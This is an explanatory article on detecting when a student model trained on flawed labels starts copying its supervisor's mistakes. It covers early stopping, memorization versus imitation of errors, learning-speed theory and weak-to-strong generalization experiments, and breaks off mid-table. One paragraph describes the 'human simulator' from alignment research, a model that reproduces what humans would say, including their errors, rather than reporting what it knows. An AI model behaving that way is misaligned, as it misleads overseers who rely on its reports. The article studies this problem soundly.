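# Detecting When a Model Starts to Learn Its Supervisor's Mistakes Without Ground Truth

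## Training on flawed labels and the question of when to stop

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph or an email, with a label, such as "dog" or "spam". Training adjusts the model until its answers resemble the labels. The labels may come from a radiologist, a crowd of paid annotators, a web scraper or, often, another model, and all of these sources make mistakes. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

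The *supervisor* is the person or model that provides the training labels, the *student* is the model that trains on them, and the *ground truth* is the set of correct labels. An experimenter can hide the ground truth from the student and use it afterwards to measure the student's accuracy. But when nobody can label a task reliably, the developer has only the supervisor's labels. The question is whether the developer can tell, from the training run alone, when the student has stopped learning the task and started learning the supervisor's mistakes.

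### How a student trains, and where it can stop

The student is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters, and for each input it outputs a probability for every possible label. A loss function compares that output with the supervisor's label and returns a number that is larger the worse they match. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and about 2.30 when it is 10%. The *training loss* is the average loss over the training set. At each step, the training procedure takes a small batch of examples, computes which way to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, and moves them all slightly that way. This is called gradient descent, and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

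The training procedure does not use the ground truth. Song and colleagues' update rule for flawed data replaces the true label with the supervisor's label and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. A step towards a wrong label therefore lowers the loss just as a step towards a right one does.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. *Early stopping* means ending training, or choosing a checkpoint, before the training loss has reached its minimum. The standard method is to set aside some examples as a validation set, score the model on them after every epoch, and stop once the score has failed to improve for a fixed number of epochs, which *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) calls the "patience". The checkpoint with the best score becomes the final model. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng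 and Liu, 2025) treats early stopping as model selection, where a training run produces a series of candidates and the task is to pick the one closest to the true concept. On that view, one can let the run finish and choose a checkpoint afterwards.

Two scores matter in deciding when to stop training. *Clean accuracy* is the share of the student's answers that match the ground truth. *Agreement* is the share of inputs on which two labellers, here the student and the supervisor, give the same answer. *Oracle stopping* picks the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy. It needs the ground truth, so it can serve only as a benchmark. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) say in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this kind of stopping "cheats".

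### A model that gets worse while its training improves

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 training emails as spam or not spam, 800 correctly and 200 wrongly. The table compares two checkpoints from the same training run.

| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 800 emails the supervisor got right | 780 | 795 |
| Correct among the 200 emails the supervisor got wrong | 120 | 40 |
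| Clean accuracy | 90% | 83.5% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 86% | 95.5% |

Adding the first two rows gives clean accuracy, which is 900 correct answers for the early checkpoint and 835 for the later one. Because there are only two possible answers, a student that is wrong where the supervisor is wrong must have given the supervisor's answer. The early checkpoint therefore agrees with the supervisor on 860 emails (780 + 80), and the later one on 955 (795 + 160).

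Someone without the ground truth can compute only the bottom row, agreement with the supervisor, which rises by 9.5 points. The training loss will normally fall at the same time, but not always, because it depends on the model's probabilities while agreement depends only on its top answer. The model has lost 6.5 points of clean accuracy even though training appears to be going well by every available measure. It gained 15 correct answers where the supervisor was right and lost 80 where the supervisor was wrong, and all 95 changes raised agreement.

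Knowing that the supervisor is right 80% of the time would not help much. If the student is correct on *x* of the 800 emails the supervisor labels correctly and *y* of the 200 it labels incorrectly, they agree on *x* + 200 − *y* emails. The early checkpoint's 86% agreement therefore means only that *x* − *y* = 660, so its clean accuracy could be anywhere from 66% (*x* = 660, *y* = 0) to 94% (*x* = 800, *y* = 140). Higher agreement limits how far the student can surpass its supervisor. At 95.5% agreement, the student's accuracy must be between 75.5% and 84.5%, and at 100% it equals the supervisor's, as Burns and colleagues point out.

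Both checkpoints surpass the supervisor. When a stronger student trained only on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor, researchers call it *weak-to-strong generalization*. They measure it by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which is the student's gain over its supervisor divided by the gain it would make if it trained on ground truth. If training on correct labels would have brought this student to 95%, the early checkpoint has a PGR of 10/15, or 67%, and the later one 3.5/15, or 23%. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes this kind of slow decline towards the supervisor's level as a widely documented result of training for too long.

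### Memorizing a mistake and imitating one

Between the two checkpoints, the number of emails on which the student gave the supervisor's wrong answer rose by 80. This increase could have happened in two quite different ways, and the table cannot show which.

*Memorization* here means fitting the wrong label of a particular training example without systematically changing the answers to new inputs. For example, the supervisor accidentally marks one newsletter as spam, and the student memorizes that label. *Imitation of errors* means learning a rule that reproduces the supervisor's mistakes on new inputs as well. For example, the supervisor marks every email that mentions an invoice as spam, and the student learns to do the same. If the 80 emails reflect only memorization, the student may still be close to 90% accurate on tomorrow's mail, but if they reflect imitation, it will repeat the supervisor's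 mistakes there too.

The research literature often uses "memorization" for both. Yuan and colleagues say in a footnote that the word has no formal definition, and they use it for fitting whatever label an example carries. But Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a formal definition that separates the two cases well. An example's memorization score is the probability, over many training runs, that the model gives the example its assigned label when the example is in the training set, minus the same probability when it is left out. Feldman suggests regarding a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5.

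In a made-up example, the mislabelled newsletter might be classified as spam in 95% of runs that include it and 5% of runs that don't, a score of 0.90. A genuine invoice mislabelled as spam might be classified as spam in 95% of runs that include it and 90% of runs that don't, a score of 0.05. The student fits both wrong labels equally well, but it would have got the invoice wrong anyway because it had already learned the rule from hundreds of other emails. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, describe wrong labels of this sort as learned without memorization. They also warn that the score is low when both probabilities are low, which means that the student never fit the label. Telling these two cases apart requires looking at each probability separately.

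Feldman's definition of memorization covers both correct and wrong labels. He mainly argues that a model often needs to memorize rare examples to be accurate, so memorizing individual labels is not in itself a fault.

A cruder measure uses only a single training run. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, define the memorized fraction as the share of wrongly labelled training examples on which the student gives the wrong label. In the email example, it rises from 40% (80 of 200) to 80% (160 of 200). Despite its name, the fraction would rise in the same way if the student had learned the invoice rule instead of memorizing individual labels. Baygorrea and Gomes bring up the same problem with their own, more refined measure, which cannot distinguish memorizing individual labels from learning structure in the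 errors when it is computed on the training set alone. For reference, they compute the same measure on held-out examples with errors drawn from the same process.

In AI alignment, the worry is that a model will learn to imitate its human supervisors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a hypothetical model trained on human answers to questions about a scene. A "direct translator" would report what the model has worked out about the scene, while a "human simulator" would predict what a human would say on seeing it. The two fit the data equally well if the humans answer every training question correctly, but the simulator fits better if they make a mistake, because it copies the mistake.

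### Which errors a student can learn

Whether there is anything to imitate depends on the supervisor's errors.

A *random error* is one that nobody could predict from the input. For example, a clerk entering survey forms occasionally hits the wrong key, whatever the form says. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also counts inconsistent human judgments and the chance variation in a language model's sampled answers as random errors. In symmetric noise, the simplest mathematical version, every wrong label is equally likely. With ten classes and an error rate of 18%, each of the nine wrong labels turns up 2% of the time. Because these errors follow no rule, a student can learn them only by memorizing them one by one.

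*Class-dependent* errors vary with the true answer. In Song and colleagues' example, people mistake a dog for a cat more often than for a fish. Every photograph in a class has the same chance of receiving a given label, so a table with one row per true class and one column per assigned label completely describes a supervisor with such errors.

Label errors are *input-dependent* when the risk of mislabelling also varies between examples of the same class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) observes that a blurry X-ray is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one, even if both patients have the same disease.

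A *predictable error* follows a pattern in the input that the student can learn, like the rule about invoices. The other distinctions concern only what the risk of error varies with, so they don't settle whether an error is predictable. A radiologist who guesses at blurry films makes input-dependent errors in no consistent direction, but a student can learn to reproduce the errors of one who calls every blurry film healthy. Class-dependent errors can also be predictable or not. If a supervisor labels one wolf in ten a dog, "wolf" is still the best guess for a picture of a wolf. If the supervisor mislabels six in ten this way, the student that fits the labels best will label wolves "dog". Toner and Storkey call noise *class-preserving* when the most probable label for every input is still the correct one, which isn't true when six wolves in ten are labeled dogs.

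Human feedback on chatbots may well contain predictable errors. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' condition while they work can bias their judgments in a consistent direction on certain kinds of prompt, and that raters who share working conditions can share the bias. A reward model would then probably learn this bias.

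Predictability also depends on the student's abilities, because a student can predict only the patterns it can represent. Two supervisors with equal error rates can therefore differ greatly in their value to the same student. Li and Cai (2026) develop this point mathematically in *Accuracy Is Not Value*.

### Why a validation set may not help

In ordinary machine learning, practitioners use a validation set to decide when to stop training. Here the supervisor also labelled the validation set, so the validation score measures agreement with the supervisor on new inputs, which can differ greatly from clean accuracy. Toner and Storkey illustrate the gap with eight images that a web scraper labelled "chihuahua", four of which show muffins. A classifier that identifies all eight correctly scores 50% against the labels and 100% against the truth.

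A constant handicap of that sort would do no harm if it left the ranking of checkpoints unchanged, but predictable errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose the student had not trained on the 1,000 emails in the table and we used them for validation. The supervisor's rule about invoices would have shaped their labels too, so the later checkpoint would score higher, 95.5% against 86%, and be selected. Toner and Storkey describe a version of this problem with numerical targets. If someone adds a small positive amount to the targets in both the training and validation sets, the student learns to predict values that are too high. Early stopping is unlikely to correct this because the validation targets are too high as well.

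When errors are random, a mistake on a training email has no connection with a mistake on a validation email, so a student cannot raise its validation score by memorizing mistakes. The supervisor's validation labels may then still be a usable guide. But whoever runs the training seldom knows which kind of error is more common, and finding out seems to require some of the missing correct labels. Yuan and colleagues also stress that every example set aside for validation is one fewer to train on.

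### What counts as a label-free signal

A *label-free signal* is a quantity that can be computed during training without any ground-truth label. Despite the name, it may use the supervisor's labels, as well as the student's parameters and outputs at any checkpoint, unlabelled inputs, other students, and labels the experimenter assigns at random. Examples include the training loss, agreement with the supervisor on old or new inputs, and what Yuan and colleagues call *prediction changes*, the number of training examples on which the student's answer has changed since the previous epoch. Clean accuracy does not qualify, and neither does the memorized fraction, since computing it requires knowing which labels are wrong.

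The condition must cover the whole stopping rule, including any thresholds. In the email example, "stop when agreement reaches 86%" would find the better checkpoint, and measuring agreement takes no ground truth, but the 86% figure came from a table that included clean accuracy. A rule with a threshold tuned on correct labels depends on ground truth. A known error rate for the supervisor is also information about the ground truth, which somebody must have obtained or assumed. Experimenters may still use correct labels afterwards to judge a rule, provided the labels played no part in choosing the checkpoint. The natural score is the clean accuracy the rule loses relative to oracle stopping. With only the two checkpoints above to choose from, a rule that picks the one with higher agreement loses 6.5 points.

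## Why gradient descent can learn the true pattern before the errors

Early stopping can help only if the student learns the task faster than it learns the supervisor's mistakes. Training isn't designed to produce this order, but it often does because gradient descent learns different patterns at different speeds. In simple models, we can calculate those speeds.

### Each pattern has its own speed

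Suppose the labels are numbers, such as spam scores, and the student minimizes the squared difference between its scores and the supervisor's. We can write the supervisor's scores as a sum of *components*, each a fixed pattern over the possible inputs. One component might be high for emails full of links and low for others, while another might vary with the time of day. If the components are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, the student's total squared error is the sum of its squared errors on the components.

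Say that the supervisor's scores contain some component with size *a*. The student has a feature that follows the same pattern with strength √*s*, and it multiplies this feature by an adjustable weight *w*, which starts at zero. The component then has size *c* = √*s* × *w* in the student's scores and adds ½(*c* − *a*)² to the loss. The slope of that loss with respect to *w* is √*s* × (*c* − *a*), so gradient descent changes *w* at the rate √*s* × (*a* − *c*). Any change in *w* changes *c* by √*s* times as much, so *c* itself grows at the rate *s* × (*a* − *c*). The strength of the feature counts twice, because a weak feature receives a small push and each push has a small effect. With infinitely small steps, a simplification known as gradient flow, the result after time *t* is

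*c*(*t*) = *a* × (1 − exp(−*s* × *t*))

The student has learned 63% of the component at time 1/*s* and 95% at time 3/*s*. The speed *s* determines how quickly the student approaches the component's final value, which is set by the size *a*. The formula is the same whether the component belongs to the truth or to the supervisor's mistakes.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) uses this formula for two-layer neural networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. In ordinary networks, the features change during training, which changes the speeds, so the formula is only a guide.

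### A worked case with two components

Let the truth be component 1, with size 1 and speed 1. The supervisor reproduces it perfectly but adds a mistake of size 0.5 on component 2, which has speed 0.01. The supervisor's squared error is therefore 0.5² = 0.25. The student's squared error at time *t* is

exp(−2*t*) + 0.25 × (1 − exp(−0.01*t*))²

where the first term is the part of the truth that the student has yet to learn and the second is the part of the mistake that it has already copied.

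| Time | Truth learned | Mistake learned | Squared error against the truth | Squared distance from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The error is lowest at about *t* = 4.6, where the student is about 400 times more accurate than its supervisor. After that, nearly all further reduction in the training loss, which is proportional to the last column, comes from copying the mistake. The exact stopping time matters little here, since the error stays below 0.01 from about *t* = 2.3 to *t* = 22. This range is wide only because the student learns the truth a hundred times faster than the mistake. The algebra doesn't guarantee that order, and the student would learn the mistake first if the mistake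 had the higher speed.

### What sets the speeds

When the student updates to fit one example, its outputs on other inputs also change. The *kernel* is a function of two inputs that measures how much fitting one changes the output on the other. The components in the formula are the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are the patterns that keep their shape when these effects spread across inputs, and the speeds are the corresponding eigenvalues. The student learns a pattern quickly if the pattern takes similar values on inputs the student treats as similar, because the updates then add up. If the pattern takes opposite values on those inputs, the updates largely cancel and the student learns it slowly.

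Suppose the supervisor scores ten nearly identical spam emails, correctly giving eight of them +1 and wrongly giving two −1. Suppose also that a push on one email moves the student's output by 1 unit on that email and by 0.9 on each of the other nine. The ten labels average 0.6, and the student learns this shared part at a speed of 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, because the pushes on all ten emails add up. Subtracting the average from the labels leaves +0.4 on eight emails and −1.6 on two. These remainders sum to zero, so their pushes mostly cancel, and the student learns them at a speed of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

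The student therefore learns the shared part 91 times faster. On the two mislabelled emails, its output first rises towards 0.6, which is on the correct side of zero. Only at about *t* = 4.7 does the output fall below zero, so that the student starts to give the wrong label. A new email that resembles all ten equally would keep a score of about 0.59 throughout, because pushes that sum to zero over the ten also cancel on the new one, so the student has only memorized the two wrong labels. But if the supervisor had scored all ten emails −1, the student would have learned the mistake at the speed of 9.1.

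Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, find the same cancellation in the gradients of neural networks. They prove for infinitely wide two-layer networks that similar inputs produce gradients in similar directions at the start of training, and they observe the same pattern in networks of up to five layers. Flipping a label reverses the direction of its example's gradient. Within a class, the summed gradient of the mislabelled examples therefore points almost exactly opposite to that of the correctly labelled ones. If the errors are random and affect fewer than half of the examples, the correctly labelled examples set the direction of each step, and the mislabelled ones only make it shorter. The loss on the mislabelled examples rises during this phase.

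The correct labels lose their majority advantage as the student fits them. In the email example, once the student outputs 0.6 for all ten emails, the eight correct labels are each 0.4 away and the two wrong labels are each 1.6 away, so each group exerts a total push of 3.2, in opposite directions. From that point, the student can lower its loss only by telling the emails apart. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin find that in real networks the balance shifts around the point where error on correctly labelled test data is lowest.

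### Theorems for random errors

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves the earliest theorem on learning order for a linear classifier. The inputs form two clouds of points centred at **v** and −**v**, and the true label of an input is the cloud it comes from. A coin flip replaces each true label with probability Δ, so about Δ/2 of the labels are wrong. The student is a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss.

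They prove that training then has two phases. Up to some step *T*, the updates point substantially in the direction of **v**, and the student's accuracy on the mislabelled training examples, measured against the true labels, rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%. Meanwhile, the gradients of the correctly labelled examples shrink and those of the mislabelled ones grow. In the second phase, if training continues forever, the student memorizes every wrong label.

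The theorem requires the spread of the clouds in any one direction to be small, and it holds with a probability approaching 1 as the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together. It also requires the number of dimensions to be between (1 − Δ/2) times the number of examples and the number of examples itself. With 20% of labels wrong, for instance, 1,000 examples would require between 800 and 1,000 dimensions. The lower limit ensures enough directions unrelated to **v** for the student to memorize everything. The conclusion about memorization applies to the training examples and does not establish how much accuracy the student loses on new inputs.

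*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyzes a network that learns its own features, and covers its performance on new inputs. Each input has two patches, one with a signal that reveals the true class and one with random noise. The supervisor flips each label with a fixed probability below one half, and the student is a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every patch. At the end of the first stage of training, the student predicts the true label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. By the time the training loss is close to zero, it has memorized a constant fraction of the wrong labels, and its error rate on test inputs is at least half the flipping probability. For example, if the supervisor flips 20% of the labels in each class, the student gets at least 10% of test inputs wrong.

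This lower bound on the error depends on an unusual choice of test inputs. Each one contains the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example, with fresh noise added. The paper presents this as a stand-in for irrelevant features that recur in real data, such as a common background in photographs. A student that has linked a noise patch to a wrong label will repeat the mistake when the patch reappears. In the example of the ten emails, no such feature recurs, so memorization does not harm new answers. The harm from memorizing random errors therefore depends on how much new inputs share the incidental details of the old ones.

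Another argument concerns the first pass through the data, when every example is new to the student. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2021) model corrupted labels as coin flips between +1 and −1. The flips average to zero, so over many examples they only shrink the student's outputs towards zero, while the correct labels move the outputs towards the right answers. According to the paper's first theorem, the squared error against the truth after one pass approaches zero as the number of examples grows.

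That seems too strong. In the proof, the loss on correct labels and the loss on coin flips go to zero together, which would require the student's output to equal both the correct label and zero. If 40% of the labels are coin flips, the output that minimizes the combined loss is 0.6 times the correct label, as it was for the ten emails. That output still has the right sign, so a student that reached it would classify every input correctly, and the argument about the order of learning still holds.

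Xu and colleagues also give a condition on the share of corrupted labels under which training beyond the first pass does no harm. They expect harm when the condition fails but do not prove it.

### Theorems for a weaker supervisor

A supervisor that is itself a model makes systematic mistakes rather than random ones. It gives the same answer to the same input every time, and it errs because it is too small or too simple for the task. Medvedev and colleagues study this case using networks with a random, fixed first layer. The supervisor has few units and learns from the correct answers, with unlimited data. The student has many more units and learns only from the supervisor's outputs. They prove that the student can beat the supervisor if training stops early enough, because the student learns the fast components of the supervisor's function, which are mostly right, before the slow ones, which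 contain much of the error.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate the student's error at every stopping time. The expected error is an average over many supervisors, each with its own random first layer and its own student, and it is the sum of two parts. The *squared bias* measures how far the average student is from the truth, and it falls during training as the students learn the task. The *variance* measures how much the students differ from one another, and it rises as each picks up the peculiarities of its own supervisor. The variance starts at zero because all students initially output zero. In the limit of long training, each student is identical to its supervisor. When the squared bias falls well before the variance rises, the student is better than its supervisor for a time in between.

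Oliveira and Paquette show that there is a limit to how much the student can improve on its supervisor. If error is scaled so that always outputting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's, no matter when training stops. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of 0.01. If the target is made of a single kind of pattern and the supervisor is wide enough, stopping at the right time brings the student's error within a constant factor of this limit. Medvedev and colleagues give a similar limit, three quarters of the square, for a much broader class of models, including students with pretrained features. Under their limit, a supervisor with an error of 0.9, which is barely better than always outputting zero, cannot produce a student with an error below about 0.61.

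In the worked case above, the student's error fell to 0.0006, far below the square of the supervisor's error (0.25² = 0.0625), which seems to break both limits. But Medvedev and colleagues' limit applies only to "shrinkage-optimal" supervisors, whose outputs can't be made more accurate by scaling them all down, and this supervisor's can. Multiplying its outputs by 0.8 changes their sizes on the two components to 0.8 and 0.4, and reduces its squared error from 0.25 to 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. A student of this more accurate supervisor does worse. It can learn at most 0.8 of the truth, because early stopping can't restore what the scaling removed. This adds at least 0.04 to its error, however well early stopping avoids the mistake on component 2. Its lowest error is about 0.041, just above Oliveira and Paquette's limit of 0.20² = 0.04.

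The same reasoning applies when the supervisor misses part of the truth entirely. Suppose the truth in the original worked case also had a third component of size 0.3 that was absent from the supervisor's scores. The student would never learn it, which would add 0.09 to its error throughout training. Its best error would be about 0.091 against the supervisor's 0.34, an improvement of less than fourfold instead of four hundredfold. Oliveira and Paquette prove a general version of this. In their example, the target consists mainly of a simple pattern, plus a faint, more complex one that the supervisor is too narrow to represent. As the number of input dimensions *d* grows, the supervisor's error and the best student's error both shrink in proportion to 1/*d*, so no stopping time gives more than a constant-factor gain.

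The student may have no ideal stopping time even when the supervisor can represent every pattern in the target. In another of their examples, the supervisor is wide enough for both the main pattern and the faint one, and its error shrinks as 1/*d*³. If the target had only the main pattern, a well-chosen stopping time would reduce the student's error to the square of the supervisor's, 1/*d*⁶. With both patterns, the best possible error is 1/*d*⁵, because by the time the student has learned the faint pattern, it has also started to copy mistakes of the same complexity that the supervisor made while fitting the main one.

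Oliveira and Paquette prove these results for formulas that approximate the networks' errors. They assume that the approximation becomes exact as *d* grows and that the student is infinitely wide. Their simulations, with *d* up to 28, match the formulas closely.

In both of these papers, only the student's last layer trains. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), the student also learns features. The inputs contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. In a picture of a dog, for example, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. The supervisor is a linear network that cannot use the hard signals, so it does no better than chance on inputs that contain only those. The student is a two-layer convolutional network that can use both kinds. It learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both, which the supervisor labels correctly using the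 easy signal alone.

Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, there is an early stopping time at which the student gives the true label for every training example, including those the supervisor mislabelled, and makes almost no errors on new inputs. They observed a later decline in accuracy but did not prove it. In a simulation with 20,000 training examples and a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate, the student became almost perfect, then got worse as it fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. Across their experiments in this setting, such students often ended up about as accurate as the supervisor or worse. They suggest that the correctly labelled examples stop contributing to the gradient once the student has fitted them, and that the wrong labels on hard inputs then make it unlearn the hard signals.

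### Beating the supervisor without stopping early

Even without early stopping, a student can avoid copying all of its supervisor's mistakes. When Oh and colleagues trained a student on 2,000 examples instead of 20,000, it fitted all of the supervisor's labels but was still more accurate than the supervisor. With 75 examples, it again fitted all the labels but did no better than the supervisor. They prove that when data are scarce, which outcome occurs depends on whether the number of examples is above a threshold.

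*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a setup that removes every advantage the student might have over its supervisor. Both are linear models with the same *p* features, trained until they fit their data exactly, without explicit regularization such as a penalty on large weights. The supervisor learns from noisy labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's answers on *m* new inputs. If *m* is at least *p*, the student has enough equations to recover the supervisor's weights exactly. If *m* is smaller, it recovers only the part of the weights that lies in the *m*-dimensional space its inputs span, and sets the rest to zero.

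This loss of information helps when it removes more of the supervisor's error than of the truth. The student tends to keep the directions in which the inputs vary most, so the benefit depends on how unevenly the variation is spread. If the variation is equal in all directions, the student loses truth and error in equal proportion and cannot outperform the supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi analyse inputs whose variance in the *i*-th direction is *i* to the power −α. For α between 1 and 2, the student outperforms the supervisor in very large models whenever the ratio *m*/*p* is fixed below 1. For α between 2 and about 2.41, the ratio must also exceed a critical value. In one setting with 400 features and α = 2.2, their theory predicted the crossover at about 34 examples, and in simulations it occurred at about 38.

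A shortage of examples can therefore partly substitute for early stopping, so the last checkpoint is not always a bad one. But a student that beats its supervisor did not necessarily stop training at the right time. These results compare the finished student only with its supervisor, not with its own earlier checkpoints, one of which may have been better.

### What the stopping times depend on

The theorems on early stopping prove that a good stopping time exists, but they do not give a developer a way to find it, because each defines the time using something that cannot be known without the ground truth. For Liu, Razavian and colleagues, *T* is the first step at which the student's weights have an inner product of at least 0.1 with **v**, the direction that separates the true classes. Oliveira and Paquette give an explicit formula, but it contains the speed of the true pattern and the supervisor's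 true error. The stopping time in Oh and colleagues' theorem depends on how strong and how common the easy signals are. In the random-feature models, a developer could estimate each component's speed from unlabelled inputs and its size from the supervisor's answers, but would still not know which components belong to the true pattern.

When the supervisor can represent the whole target, Oliveira and Paquette guarantee a large improvement for a range of stopping times. In their main example, where the supervisor has *d*³ units and the target is a pattern of degree two, the latest of these times is at least *d* times the earliest. A signal that located the change only to within an order of magnitude could still be useful in such a case.

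## What experiments show about the order of learning

Research on what networks learn first grew out of a demonstration that they can memorize random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, after replacing its labels with random ones. The networks fitted between 99.3% and 100% of the 50,000 training labels but did no better than guessing on the 10,000 test images. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

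Fitting random labels required no change to the training settings and took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set at every label error rate, and their final test error rose steadily with that rate. The design of an ordinary network therefore doesn't prevent it from memorizing a supervisor's mistakes. If the network is ever largely free of them, it must be before training ends.

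### Correct labels first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On both datasets, accuracy on held-out images peaked before accuracy on the training labels was high, then declined as the network fitted the remaining labels.

They also trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each example. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, the examples' error rates differed no more than expected by chance. Real examples are easy when they share a pattern with many others, and a network learns such patterns within one epoch.

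Arpit and colleagues also calculated the share of held-out images for which a tiny change to the image alters the network's answer, a measurement that needs no labels. This share rose sharply as the networks moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise. But it also rose, though gradually, when all the labels were correct, so a rise alone is not evidence of memorization.

These accuracy curves combine all the training examples, so they don't show how the network classifies the mislabelled ones. Liu and colleagues, whose theorem on linear classifiers appeared above, tracked those separately. They flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and trained a ResNet-34 image classifier on the result. Early in training, the network predicted the true labels of many mislabelled images, but later it predicted the wrong labels it was being trained on.

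### Mistakes made by people

In all these experiments, the supervisor's errors came from a random number generator. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) instead paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, three workers per image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. A third set, called "Worst", uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, and 40% of its labels are wrong.

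For comparison, Wei and colleagues created synthetic labels with the same error rates and the same confusions between classes as the workers' labels. If the workers labeled a certain share of trucks "automobile", the same share had that label in the synthetic set, but those trucks were chosen at random. Wei and colleagues then divided each class into five clusters of similar images and found that the workers' errors differed between clusters far more than chance could explain.

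When trained on the workers' labels instead of the synthetic ones, a ResNet-34 memorized the labels more readily and was less accurate on test images. After standard training on the Worst labels, it scored 77.7%, 9 points below its score with the matching synthetic labels. The gap was 4.4 points with majority-vote labels, and only 1.2 points in a similar experiment with 100 classes and 40% wrong labels.

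People tend to mislabel ambiguous images. A truck that looks like a car is close to many real cars, so a network that has learned to recognize cars needs little further training to call it one. If workers mislabel a whole group of similar trucks, the training updates from those labels add up instead of cancelling. Some of what Wei and colleagues call memorization may therefore be imitation of errors. Their measure, which counts the images on which the network is more than 95% confident, cannot distinguish memorization from imitation, but the lower accuracy on new images suggests imitation.

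Even so, the network's early predictions seem to remain useful with human labels. Liu and colleagues developed a training method that rewards the network for staying close to its earlier outputs. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, this method did 1.6 points better on the human Worst labels than on the synthetic ones. If the network had copied most of the workers' mistakes from the start, holding it to its early outputs should have preserved those mistakes.

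### An apparent reversal

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports the opposite order. Its main task is modular addition, in which a network adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on half of all possible pairs, after replacing some of the correct labels with random wrong ones. Early in training, accuracy on the wrong labels consistently rose before accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with several optimizers, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

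Liu and Lu explain this through the gradient. They use *full-batch* training, in which every step uses the whole training set, so each step follows the sum of two gradients, **g**₁ from the correctly labelled examples and **g**₂ from the mislabelled ones. For a small step, the loss on the mislabelled examples falls in proportion to the dot product **g**₂ · (**g**₁ + **g**₂), and the loss on the correct ones in proportion to **g**₁ · (**g**₁ + **g**₂). Dividing each by the number of examples in its group gives the average progress per example. At the start of training, the two gradients partly opposed each other, but the loss still fell on both groups. Liu and Lu argue that it fell more per example on the mislabelled group because that group was smaller.

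Group size can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller group also contributes less to the total gradient. When the two groups' gradients oppose each other, the paper's formula predicts faster progress on the mislabelled minority only if the ratio of its average gradient length to the correct group's exceeds the square root of the ratio of correct to mislabelled examples. That threshold is about 1.5 when 30% of labels are wrong and 4.4 when 5% are.

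Modular addition may meet this condition because two pairs that share one number always have different correct answers, so the training updates from correct labels largely cancel. Random wrong labels don't have this disadvantage. Until the network discovers the rule, it has to memorize the correct answers one by one, just as it does the wrong ones.

Liu and Lu also report the reversal on MNIST, where correct labels do share obvious patterns. The table gives their results for a three-layer network. The last column adds the accuracy on wrong labels that we would expect by chance from a network that ignored those labels. If the network misses the true class on 97.14% of images and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other classes, it will match the wrong label on a ninth of 97.14%, or 10.79%.

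| | Correct labels fitted | Wrong labels fitted | Wrong labels matched by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, epoch 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
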